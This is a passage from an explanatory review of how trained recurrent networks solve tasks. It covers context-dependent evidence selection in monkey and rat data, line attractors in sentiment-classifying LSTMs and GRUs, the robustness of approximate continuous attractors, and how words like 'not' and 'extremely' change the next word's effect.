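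The researchers compared the shapes of averaged trajectories from the network and the monkeys' neurons, without fitting the network to the neurons. The comparison shows that a single circuit can receive both kinds of evidence, count only one, and produce activity much like the monkeys'. It doesn't show that the monkeys' prefrontal cortex has a selection vector that changes direction with context. Measuring a selection vector requires knowing how the state settles after being pushed in many directions, and activity averaged over noisy dot stimuli doesn't reveal that.

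Fitting models directly to the recordings left the question open. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found that two linear models performed equally well, one in which the recurrent dynamics changed with context and another in which context subtly changed the inputs.

### Three ways to discount a pulse

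Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, worked out what all such solutions have in common. Mante and Sussillo are among the co-authors, so the paper partly revises their own earlier conclusion. Let s be the selection vector and i the push from a pulse of one kind of evidence. To solve the task, a network needs s·i to be larger when that evidence is relevant than when it is irrelevant. The difference between the two contexts is

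Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

where a bar marks the average over the contexts and Δ the difference between them. The second term is selection vector modulation, the mechanism from 2013. The first term covers changes in the input, which Pagan and colleagues divide into a direct part, parallel to the line attractor, and an indirect part, at right angles to it. Any network that does the task with parallel line attractors in the two contexts is some mixture of these three components.

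The two-unit network can produce each component alone. In the table below, the first vector in each pair is for the motion context and the second is for the colour context. The last two columns give the difference between the contexts in how far a motion pulse moves the state along the line.

| Mechanism | Selection vectors | Motion pulses | Difference at first | Difference in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
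| Selection vector modulation | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Indirect input modulation | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Direct input modulation | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The analysis in 2013 could not have detected changes in the input, because of the variables it used. The network can be described by its units' firing rates r or by their activations x, the values before the nonlinear function. Let W be the recurrent weights and D a diagonal matrix of the slopes at the fixed point, which depend on context. The two linearizations, with time constant τ, are

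τ dr/dt = −r + DWr + Di

τ dx/dt = −x + WDx + i

In the first equation, D multiplies both the recurrent weights and the input. In the second, it appears only in the recurrent term, so any effect of context looks like a change in the selection vector. Both equations give the same lasting effect for a pulse, but they split it differently between the input and the selection vector.

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 RNNs and analysed them using firing rates. Most of the networks still relied mainly on selection vector modulation. But they could also construct networks with any mixture of the three components, and all of these produced averaged trajectories similar to the recorded ones. The similarity between model and recorded trajectories, which had supported the 2013 mechanism, therefore can't distinguish it from the alternatives. Training had found only a small part of the range of possible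 solutions.

To get better evidence, the researchers trained rats on an auditory version of the task. Each trial played a 1.3-second train of clicks, which came from the left or right and had a high or low pitch. Depending on the context, the rat had to judge which side or which pitch had more clicks. Because the researchers knew the time of every click, they could estimate how the neural state responded to a single click. They recorded 3,495 neurons from seven rats. The choice axes in the two contexts differed by only 1.6° on average, which supports the assumption that the lines are parallel.

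The rats differed widely, even though all did the task well. In some cases, relevant and irrelevant clicks had different effects on the choice axis almost immediately, as in direct input modulation, and in others the difference built up gradually. Even within one rat, how quickly the difference appeared for location didn't predict how quickly it appeared for pitch.

These neural differences should affect behaviour. If the network needs time to separate relevant from irrelevant clicks, a click just before the decision should influence the choice about equally in both contexts. Pagan and colleagues measured the neural effect from clicks in the first half of each train and the behavioural effect from clicks in the second half. The two measures had a correlation of −0.73 across seven rats and two kinds of evidence, and the theory had predicted the negative sign. There were only 14 data points,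 but the test was demanding because the two measures used different clicks.

The experiment could not distinguish selection vector modulation from indirect input modulation, because both build up gradually, as the table shows. Very fast recurrent dynamics could also be mistaken for direct input modulation. The framework assumes a line attractor, but Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks that integrate without one.

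### A small circuit inside the network

A selection vector describes how states move but not which connections make them move that way. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, address this by fitting a small circuit to a large network's activity. If y is the activity of the large network and x the activity of the small one, their model is

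y = Qx

dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)

Here u is the task input, w_rec and w_in hold the small circuit's recurrent and input connections, and f replaces negative values with zero. Each column of Q is the pattern of activity in the large network that corresponds to one node of the small circuit. The fitting procedure finds Q and the connections together, and requires the small circuit both to reproduce the large network's activity and to perform the task.

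Langdon and Engel applied this to an RNN with 50 units. A circuit of eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice, explained 96% of the variance in held-out activity. The sensory nodes excited the matching choice nodes, and each context node inhibited the sensory nodes irrelevant in that context.

The researchers then checked whether the large network contained this circuit. If it does, QᵀW_rec Q should approximately equal w_rec, where W_rec holds the large network's recurrent weights. The two matrices correlated at 0.89, although the fit had used only activity. The researchers also tested the circuit by changing the large network's weights. Changing the small circuit's connection from node j to node i corresponds to adding a multiple of q_i q_jᵀ to W_rec, where q_i and q_j are columns of Q. When they weakened the inhibition from the motion context node to the colour nodes,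 colour began to influence the network's choices on motion trials, as the small circuit had predicted. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because a wrong circuit could match the activity and still fail to predict the effect of changing the weights.

When the fitting was repeated on 200 trained RNNs, the resulting circuits fell into three clusters that differed in how symmetrically they treated the stimuli. Circuits in all three clusters inhibited irrelevant evidence.

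When Langdon and Engel fitted the model to the 2013 monkey recordings, they again found that irrelevant evidence was suppressed, contrary to the original analysis. The fitted circuit matched the activity within its own subspace well (r² of 0.88 for monkey A and 0.76 for monkey F), but this subspace held only 11% and 7% of the total variance. Fitting the model with the recurrent connections between nodes fixed at zero gave other axes in the same recordings, along which irrelevant evidence was much less suppressed. The recordings therefore contain both strongly and weakly suppressed signals of the irrelevant evidence, and the question is which of them drives the monkey's choice.

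Langdon and Engel support their suppression account with evidence from an RNN and from monkeys. They trained a linear decoder to read motion evidence from the RNN's activity, and it detected a strong motion signal even on colour trials, when motion was irrelevant. Stimulating the network along the decoder's axis barely changed its choices, whereas equally strong stimulation along the small circuit's motion axis shifted them. No such stimulation was possible in the monkeys, but irrelevant evidence was less suppressed on error trials than on correct ones. This fits the suppression account but doesn't establish it, because something else, such as a lapse in attention to the cue, could cause both the error and the weaker suppression.

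Suppression and the selection vector may also be compatible. Langdon and Engel found the same selection vector mechanism in their own RNNs and regard it as a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. Pagan and colleagues classify the idealized circuit as pure indirect input modulation and object that it covers only a small part of the possible solutions, so it can't explain the differences between individuals. Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of coordinates, because a linearization in activations would classify any of these networks as pure selection vector modulation. Pagan and colleagues also warn against inferring a signal's effect from its size, since even a large signal has no lasting effect if it is orthogonal to the selection vector.

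### Finding the weights that matter

Other methods link weights to dynamics by measuring how much of the weight matrix the task needs. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, fit recorded trajectories with a simplified RNN whose weight matrix is a sum of a few terms of the form mnᵀ, where m and n are vectors with one entry per unit. The number of terms is the matrix's rank. With a single term, the recurrent input always points along m, and n determines how much each unit contributes to it.

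A fitted network with only one term in its weight matrix reproduced the trajectories of unconstrained RNNs trained on context-dependent integration. Truncating the trained weight matrix instead required keeping its four or five largest components to reach similar accuracy. The fitted network had two populations of units that were not apparent in the original weights, each receiving strong input from one of the context signals. Silencing either population impaired the fitted network's performance in only one context. Valente and colleagues silenced the same units in the original network and saw the same effect.

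Rank-one networks fitted to the monkey recordings had an R² of 0.66 for monkey A and 0.57 for monkey F on conditions left out of the fit. In the network fitted to monkey A, 570 of the 727 units could be silenced without much effect on performance. This is a prediction about the monkey's neurons, but it could not be tested in these recordings by silencing them.

Fitting a rank-one model also limits which mechanisms can be identified. In firing rates, the model's recurrent matrix is Dmnᵀ, whose left eigenvector is n in every context. The selection vector therefore can't change direction between contexts, and context can act only through the input. Pagan and colleagues also note that selection vector modulation needs rank two or higher. Since most of their trained networks relied on this modulation, a rank-one model might match a network's trajectories but give the wrong explanation of how the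 network selects evidence.

Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, keep the trained weights and look for the parts that affect the dynamics. They remove a direction a, a vector of length 1, from the weight matrix:

Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

Krause and colleagues then measure how far this moves the network's next state. At any one state, the most important direction is the direction of the recurrent input Wr, since removing it cancels all of that input. They repeat the measurement at more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories and combine the results into a ranked set of operative dimensions.

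The size of a principal component of the weight matrix is a poor guide to its importance for the task. Krause and colleagues found that 15 operative dimensions of the matrix's column space were enough to preserve performance in 100-unit networks trained on context-dependent integration, by a lenient standard that allowed up to four times the original error. One example network needed 88 principal components to meet the same standard. When components were added in order of size, one network succeeded on certain trials with 60 components but failed on them with 61, because the extra component slightly changed the dynamics near the start of the trial and sent the state toward the wrong choice.

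The operative dimensions depend on which states the researchers sample, and dimensions computed from random states performed much worse. Because of this dependence, researchers can compute a separate set for each context. A network rebuilt from the dimensions of one context did poorly in the other, whereas dimensions computed from trials with one choice also worked fairly well for the opposite choice. This fits the picture of two line attractors, in which the dynamics are similar along each line but differ between the two lines.

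## Reading a review word by word: sentiment classification

The networks in the last section received their evidence as two streams of numbers, in which the sign of each number showed which answer it favoured. In a written review, by contrast, every word in the vocabulary is a different input, and most words have no bearing on whether the writer liked the restaurant. Training therefore has to determine both how much each word counts and how to add the words up. Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied this task, called sentiment classification, and found that most of their networks solved it with an approximate line attractor.

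### Four kinds of network and a word counter

They trained LSTMs, GRUs, update gate RNNs (a simpler gated design) and vanilla RNNs, which have no gates. Each type learned to label texts as positive or negative on three data sets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 strongly worded film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). For each combination of network type and data set, they analysed the networks that did best on a validation set.

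The baseline was a bag-of-words classifier, which gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. Because it ignores word order, "the food was good, not bad" and "the food was bad, not good" get the same score. The table gives accuracies on test reviews.

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
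| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update gate RNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

The gated networks beat the bag-of-words baseline by about two points on Yelp. On IMDB the baseline beat all four networks, and on SST it beat two of them. In the follow-up study by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, the LSTM scored 91.59% on IMDB against the baseline's 89.47%, but the other three networks stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. An explanation therefore mostly has to show how a recurrent network does about as well as a bag-of-words model.

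### One review as a trajectory

The table uses an invented review, "Slow service, bland soup, but the dessert was superb and the staff were lovely." Its numbers are also made up, and show how far each word moves the hidden state along a line that runs from negative to positive.

| Word | Movement | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| slow | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| service | 0 | −0.6 |
| bland | −0.9 | −1.5 |
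| soup | 0 | −1.5 |
| but | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| the | 0 | −1.6 |
| dessert | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| was | 0 | −1.5 |
| superb | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| and the staff were | 0 | −0.1 |
| lovely | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Two complaints move the state far to the negative side, and two compliments move it back. The network's output at any point before the last word would classify the review as negative.

The trajectories in the trained networks look much like this. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the paper's main example, the state starts near the middle. Words such as "amazing" move it a step toward one end, words such as "horrible" move it a step toward the other, and neutral words barely move it. This pattern isn't visible in the activity of single units, most of which rise and fall with no obvious interpretation.

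### From a flat cloud of states to a line

The researchers first applied PCA to all the LSTM's states as it read 1,000 test reviews. Two or three components explained about 90% of the variance. In an untrained network, the states for the same reviews were much higher-dimensional, so the low dimensionality comes from training and not from the text.

Many kinds of dynamics could produce a flat cloud. If the network has a line attractor, its slow points should form a curve along the direction of the readout vector, and without input the state should fall onto that curve and stay there. Positive and negative words should also push the state in different directions, and the recurrent dynamics should convert those pushes into movement along the curve. Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked each of these predictions.

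They started the network from randomly chosen states it had visited and gave it no input. Its speed, relative to the length of the state vector, fell almost to zero within a few steps and was often low from the start. The network is therefore usually close to a slow point while reading.

A numerical search then found about 500 slow points, which lay along a curve whose main direction matched the readout vector. The number of points has no special meaning, unlike the eight memories of the flip-flop, because different searches can stop at different places on the same continuous curve. The researchers also traced the curve in the full state space with a method that doesn't rely on PCA, and the points fell in the same order as in the PCA plot. The curve is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of projecting hundreds of dimensions onto two.

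### What survives 175 words

The eigenvalues of the recurrent Jacobian at each slow point show how long the network can retain information about earlier words. Nearly all the modes were stable, and only a few had eigenvalues of magnitude close to 1. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens (roughly, words), while the average Yelp review has about 175 words. The next two modes had time constants of about 100 tokens, and the rest decayed faster.

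Time constants of 1,000 and 100 correspond to eigenvalues of about 0.999 and 0.99, which over 175 steps leave

0.999^175 ≈ 0.84 and 0.99^175 ≈ 0.17

How quickly a mode decays can change the classification. Suppose a review opens with praise worth +1 and ends 175 words later with a complaint worth −0.5, with only neutral words in between. In the slowest mode, the praise has decayed to 0.84 by the end, so the total is 0.84 − 0.5 = +0.34 and the review counts as positive. In a mode with a time constant of 100 words, the praise has decayed to 0.17, so the total is 0.17 − 0.5 = −0.33 and the review counts as negative.

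The modes with time constants near 100 are also slow enough to affect the result, especially for words in the last part of a review. The researchers accepted that several modes probably contribute, but they analyzed only the slowest in detail.

### How the network weighs a word

The lasting effect of a word x, like that of a pulse in the context-dependent task, depends on the dot product of its immediate push, J_inp x, with the left eigenvector l_1 of the slowest mode. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this dot product, l_1·J_inp x, the input projection.

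To measure it, they used the weights of a bag-of-words classifier to choose 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. On average, the input projections of the positive and negative words were large and had opposite signs, while those of the neutral words were close to zero. This held at slow points all along the curve. The right eigenvector r_1, which gives the direction of the lasting movement, was far more closely aligned with the curve than random vectors were.

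These pieces combine into a formula for the score. Let w be the readout vector and λ the eigenvalue of the slowest mode. Keeping only that mode, a review of T words gets the score

score ≈ constant + Σ_t λ^(T−t) β(x_t), where β(x) = (w·r_1)(l_1·J_inp x)

If λ is 1, each word x adds the same amount, β(x), wherever it appears in the text, as in a bag-of-words classifier. Along this line, the recurrent network adds up word weights, although it can compute far more complicated functions of a text.

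The formula predicts that shuffling the words of a review should hardly affect its classification. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled Yelp reviews, the gated networks lost about four points of accuracy, falling to near the bag-of-words level, and the vanilla RNN lost none. A line attractor can therefore account for most of a gated network's accuracy, but not for its advantage over the bag-of-words baseline, which depends on word order in phrases such as "not good" and "extremely good".

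A word's position also matters a little. In the Yelp GRU, a word's effect on the score starts large and takes about 50 tokens to settle to its lasting value, so the last words of a review get extra weight. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 blank tokens to the end of every review to let these temporary effects fade, test accuracy fell by only 0.05 points, or 20 reviews. The first words also count for more than those in the middle, because training had placed the network's starting state away from the line, where the network responds more strongly to sentiment words. Accuracy fell by 0.17 points, or 68 reviews, when they removed the component of the starting state responsible for this effect.

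### Where the linear account fails

The formula comes from a linearization whose one-step error is around 10% of the length of the whole state vector. That error could be larger than the movement a word causes. For example, if the state had length 10 and a word moved it by 0.5, a 10% error would be a distance of 1, twice the movement.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that a linearized version of the LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM itself, which they attribute to small errors that accumulate over the course of a review. A line attractor would make such errors especially harmful because it stores any movement along the line, whether it comes from evidence or from a mistake in the approximation. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, a steady error of 0.01 per step along the line adds up to 1.6 after 175 steps, which is larger than the final value of +1.0 for the invented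 review above.

A linear model trained directly on the task was only around 3% worse than the LSTM, so this failure doesn't mean that the task needs nonlinear dynamics. Linear integration is enough for most of the task, but the linear systems computed from the LSTM are not accurate enough to replace it over a whole review. They are better evidence about what a word does at a given place on the line than about the network's final answer.

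The vanilla RNN trained on Yelp didn't fit the pattern. It had an unstable oscillation, visible in the distribution of its hidden states, which the researchers describe as another solution. Its accuracy was 92.96%, slightly below that of bag of words. The vanilla RNN in the follow-up study had the same accuracy and was the only network that lost no accuracy when the words were shuffled. A network can thus behave like a word counter without the clean line of slow points found in the LSTM, so the shuffling test alone can't show which mechanism a network has.

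The slow points on a single line have different time constants and linearization errors, and probably drift at different speeds. In a review published by NeurIPS, one reviewer asked whether evidence accumulates faster where the drift is larger. Maheswaranathan and colleagues didn't analyse this in the published paper. It matters for the formula because if λ, l_1 and J_inp change along the line, then β(x) changes too, and "superb" may count for more in a review that is already favourable than in one that isn't. The measurements show that positive and negative words keep their opposite signs along the line, but they don't show that each word keeps the same weight.

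The same reviewer noticed that the LSTM and the vanilla RNN on SST seemed to show opposite trends in accuracy and in input projections. If so, a clear separation between positive and negative words is not enough to make a network accurate. The reviewer also asked whether "no input" should be represented by zero, by the average of all words, or by the average of neutral words. The published paper reports that the average of all words gave the same results, but it does not report this check for neutral words, which the network receives between pieces of evidence. The requested analysis of "not bad" appeared only in the follow-up study.

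### Would small changes destroy the line?

A more general objection is that an exact line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 at every point, and almost any change to the weights, however small, will move that eigenvalue away from 1. Training by small random steps would therefore never produce an exact line attractor, and a brain whose synapses fluctuate could not maintain one. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, accept this objection and explain why it is less serious than it seems.

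Their example has two units that inhibit each other. In continuous time, and with w for the strength of the inhibition, it is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − w x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − w x₁]₊

where [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. If w is exactly 1, every pair of non-negative values that sum to 1 is a fixed point, and together these points form a line attractor. The difference d = x₁ − x₂ gives the position on the line, so it can serve as the stored quantity.

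While both units are active, subtracting the second equation from the first shows that d changes at the rate (w − 1)d. Adding them shows that the sum s changes at the rate 2 − (1 + w)s. The sum settles with a time constant of about 0.5 whether w is 0.99, 1 or 1.01, so the state always moves quickly to a line very close to the old one. Only the slow movement along the line depends on the exact value of w. The table shows how a stored difference of 0.5 changes over time.

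| w | Fixed points | d after 10 units of time | d after 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | one stable point in the middle | 0.45 | practically 0 |
| 1 | the whole line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.01 | a saddle in the middle and a stable point at each end | 0.55 | 1 |

These three systems differ in their fixed points, but they function almost identically as memories that need to last for 10 units of time.

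Ságodi and colleagues show that this is true in general by applying a known theorem about dynamical systems. Suppose a system has a connected and bounded set of fixed points, and a state pushed sideways off this set returns to it at a rate that stays above some positive minimum everywhere along the set. Then after any sufficiently small and smooth change to the system, a set of the same shape remains very close to the original. It still attracts nearby states, and a state that starts on it stays on it, except perhaps at its ends. The points on this new set, called a slow manifold, may no longer be fixed, but they move slowly. The average error of a memory stored on it after time t is at most t times the greatest speed along it.

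The converse matters more for trained networks, because they don't start with an exact line attractor that is then perturbed. Ságodi and colleagues prove that if a slow manifold meets similar conditions and its greatest speed is η, then a change of size at most η would turn it into an exact continuous attractor. The speed along the curve measures how far a network is from having one.

Ságodi and colleagues tested the theory on vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs that had to remember an angle, for which the ideal attractor is a ring, not a line. The networks they examined had a slow ring, but the number of fixed points on it varied, and a few networks had slow cycles instead. Networks with different numbers of fixed points could perform equally well over the 256 steps used in training but differ widely on longer delays. Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the hidden states during training, which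 favours solutions that quickly return the state to the ring when it is pushed off, so their results may not carry over to every network trained without noise.

The reply works best when the state returns to the curve much faster than it drifts along it. The time constants differ by a factor of about 200 in the two-unit example, but in the Yelp LSTM the slowest mode is only about ten times slower than the next two. Those two modes don't have time to die out completely within a 175-word review, so the state can move somewhat to the side of the line as well as along it. "Line attractor" is best read here as an approximation. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) treats the term in the same way for a decision network, where the supposed line is a curve of slow points with two stable fixed points on it, not an attractor in the strict sense.

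### A sentiment neuron

Two years before the line attractor study, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) had offered a much simpler picture in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, with a single unit representing sentiment. They had not trained their network, an LSTM variant with 4,096 units, to classify anything. It learned to predict the next byte, roughly a letter, as it read through 82 million Amazon reviews.

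They then ran the network on labelled reviews and trained a simple classifier on its final state. On IMDB, a threshold on a single unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The researchers concluded that this unit's value contained almost all the information the network retained about sentiment. When they held the unit at 1 during text generation, the network produced positive reviews, and when they held it at −1, it produced negative ones with some positive sentences mixed in. The 2019 study of line attractors includes no comparable experiment that moves the state along the line and observes the result.

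Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, examined the same network. They trained classifiers with and without the neuron and reached a different view of its importance.

| Units available to the classifier | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |

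Leaving out the sentiment neuron made almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than that neuron alone.

The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's input but left it in the network. Their experiment shows that other units also carry information about sentiment. Radford and colleagues' intervention shows that the neuron influences the text the network generates, but not that it is the only unit that can.

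This redundancy is unsurprising if the total is stored along a direction in the whole state. Suppose a network of two units stores its total along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A total of 1 appears as 0.6 in the first unit and 0.8 in the second, and either unit is enough to recover it. If the line runs exactly along one unit's axis, the network has a sentiment neuron and the other units hold nothing of the total. If it runs at a slight angle to that axis, one unit will stand out while many others each hold a small share. Radford and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's gates, which act on each unit separately, may make directions that line up with single units more likely. Neither they nor Donnelly and Roegiest searched this network for slow points, so it isn't known whether the neuron is part of a line attractor.

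Its memory seems shorter than the Yelp LSTM's. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, and suspect that the network concentrates on the last few sentences of a long document. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, which reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used the full final state from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding the word once hardly affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but adding it ten times reduced accuracy to 50.30%. In a steady accumulator, one positive word should change the answer only for texts whose total was already close to zero. The network's memory may be shorter partly because it reads bytes. An English word with its space takes about six bytes, so a memory that lasts 1,000 steps covers fewer than 200 words.

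Work on transformers has also moved from single units to directions. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token and updates these vectors layer by layer, whereas a recurrent network compresses the text into one running state. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, found a direction in the transformer's vectors that separates positive from negative text. Removing the component along this direction from every token lowered accuracy on a set of SST examples from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so its vector must be storing a summary of the words before it, somewhat as a recurrent network's state holds the total so far.

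A direction can determine whether a text is positive or negative without containing everything that distinguishes the two. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, wrote positive and negative versions of the same events in four tones and for four audiences, and compared the vectors that Llama, Mistral and Gemma models produced for them. They computed one shared sentiment direction from some of the events. On other events, the average difference between positive and negative texts, across either tones or audiences, pointed in nearly the same direction. But for an individual pair of texts, removing this direction left 83% to 91% of the difference's length, and part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. Adding the tone components to Llama's activity as it wrote changed the tone of the text, while 98.7% of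 the outputs kept the intended sentiment.

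## How a network handles "not good" and "extremely good"

Adding up word weights cannot explain why the gated networks lost about four points of accuracy on shuffled Yelp reviews. *Baseline Needs More Love* (2018) reports that accuracy also drops noticeably when an LSTM is trained on shuffled Yelp reviews, and traces errors to phrases such as "not great" and "is just okay". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo set out to explain how a trained network processes phrases like these.

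### Changing what the next word does

A nonlinear network's response to a word depends on its current state, so one word can change the effect of the next, which is impossible in a single linear system. From a state h, the next word x moves the network by about J_inp(h) x, where J_inp(h) is the input Jacobian at h. If "not" pushes the state off the line attractor to a place where the input Jacobian is different, "good" will move the state differently than it would from the line. As the state relaxes back to the line, words regain their usual effects.

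A system of two numbers can do this. Let p be the position along the line and m the distance off it:

p_t = p_{t-1} + (1 + m_{t-1}) v_t

Here v_t is the valence of the current word, or how positive or negative it is. The slope of the update with respect to v is 1 + m, which corresponds to the input Jacobian. On the line m is 0, so "good", with a valence of 1, moves p from 0 to 1. If "extremely" sets m to 1, the slope is 2 and "extremely good" moves p to 2. If "not" sets m to −2, the slope is −1 and "not good" moves p to −1. The modifiers can change the effect of "good" because the update multiplies m by v, which a linear system cannot do.

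Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained a GRU on an artificial language. Each ordinary word had a valence from −2 to 2, for example "awful" (−2), "bad" (−1), "the" (0), "good" (1) and "awesome" (2). An intensifier doubled the valence of the next word, and a negator reversed the valence of the next four. Each training text had 50 randomly ordered words, and the network had to output the correct running total of valence after every word. The table shows how these rules apply to a short text.

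| Word | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | 1 |
| extremely | 0 | 1 |
| good | +2 | 3 |
| not | 0 | 3 |
| bad | +1 | 4 |
| the | 0 | 4 |
| awesome | −2 | 2 |
| good | −1 | 1 |
| good | +1 | 2 |

The last two words are the same but have opposite effects, because the negator's four-word span ends between them.

The trained network had a line attractor, and both modifiers pushed the state off it. The deflection lasted one step after "extremely" and four after "not", as the rules require. A linear estimate of the next word's effect, computed from the input Jacobian at the deflected state, was on average about 92% of the size of the network's actual response.

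The researchers also tested whether the network needed the deflection. In the linearized dynamics near the line, the push from "extremely" lined up with one mode that decayed very quickly, and the push from "not" lined up with a pair of oscillating modes. The researchers took the state just after a modifier, removed its component along the left eigenvector of one mode, and fed the network the next word. Removing the fast mode's component eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad", and removing the oscillating pair's components eliminated the effect of "not" in "not the the bad". The researchers ranked the modes by how much damage their removal did, but they needed to remove only one mode or one pair in each case, and the modifier's push had already lined up with those modes. The test would have been weak if they had needed to remove many.

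### Finding modifiers in real reviews

No rule told the Yelp network which words were modifiers, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had to find them. They started their best network, a GRU, at a state h* on the line attractor, gave it one word, and measured how much the input Jacobian changed:

ΔJ_inp = J_inp(h_mod) − J_inp(h*), where h_mod = F(h*, x_mod)

They summarized the change by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and repeated this for the 10,000 most common words. A minority of words produced far larger changes than the rest. The words above a cutoff of 0.1, which they admit is arbitrary, included "not", "never" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning". The norm counts every change in sensitivity, including changes that don't affect the score, so a large value alone doesn't show how a word affects the next one.

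For that, the researchers computed a "barcode" for each modifier. For a following word x, with w as the readout vector,

barcode(x) = w · ΔJ_inp x

Each value in a modifier's barcode is the amount that the modifier adds to a word's usual immediate effect on the score. If "awful" normally lowers the score by 1 and has a value of +1.2 in the barcode for "not", then "awful" raises the score by 0.2 when it follows "not". The researchers plotted the values for 100 positive and 100 negative words side by side. The barcode for "the" was almost flat. The barcode for "extremely" was positive for positive words and negative for negative words, and the barcode for "not" had the opposite signs.

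A barcode can have a different value for every word, so the network does not have to handle "not" by simply flipping the sign of each word's sentiment. Matching human judgements requires this flexibility. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, asked people to pick the most positive and most negative of four terms, and turned their choices into scores from −1 to 1.

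| Word | Alone | After "never" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.556 | −0.542 | −1.098 |
| easy | 0.598 | −0.112 | −0.710 |
| better | 0.486 | 0.666 | +0.180 |

Reversing the sign would give all three phrases similar negative scores, and so would subtracting a fixed amount large enough to make "never good" negative, so neither rule could make "never better" a compliment. *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2014) tested both rules on negated phrases from film reviews and found them poor predictors. The fit improved when the size of the shift depended on the negator, and improved further when the model also accounted for the words being negated.

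Negators changed the human scores more than degree adverbs such as "very" and "fairly" did. On average, negators lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 and raised those of negative words by 0.791. Degree adverbs changed scores by only about 0.2, and over a third of these changes were too small for people to notice reliably.

### Two directions off the line

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo next collected the states that the network reached after each modifier on their list. They ran PCA on these states, keeping the components perpendicular to the line attractor. Two components explained 96.2% of the variance. Within the plane they define, negators lay on one side and intensifiers on the other, so the network uses the same few directions for both.

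The two components differ mainly in how long their effects last. After a single modifier followed by blank tokens, the state returned to the line in about 5 to 10 steps. The average time constant was 2.6 tokens along the faster component and 4.3 along the slower one. At these rates, the faster component keeps about 15% of its deflection after five tokens and 2% after ten, while the slower one keeps about 31% and 10%. These averages suggest that the effects are mostly over within ten tokens, although the researchers describe them as lasting for tens of tokens.

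The barcodes of the two components look broadly similar but differ for some words. For example, the faster component changes the effect of "stars", while the slower one hardly does. "Zero" and "five" push the state only along the faster component, which suits phrases such as "zero stars" and "five stars", where the modifier comes right before the word it changes.

A compact formula describes how the input Jacobian varies across the modifiers:

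J_inp(h_mod) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σ_p [(h_mod − h*) · m_p] A_p

Each m_p is a direction off the line, and A_p is a fixed matrix that specifies how moving in that direction changes the network's response to every word. As in the two-number system, the distance off the line multiplies the next input. One such term captured 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian, two captured 96% and three captured 98%.

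The LSTM and the update gate RNN handled modifiers in much the same way. The vanilla RNN had no clear modifier subspace and scored "awesome" almost the same with or without "not" in front of it, which fits with the finding that shuffling the words had little effect on it. Vanilla RNNs could in principle use the same mechanism, but Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that they are too hard to train to do so.

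### Why PCA on all the states missed these directions

Modifiers move the network's state in directions outside the top two components of its states, and the researchers found these movements only by looking for changes in the input Jacobian.

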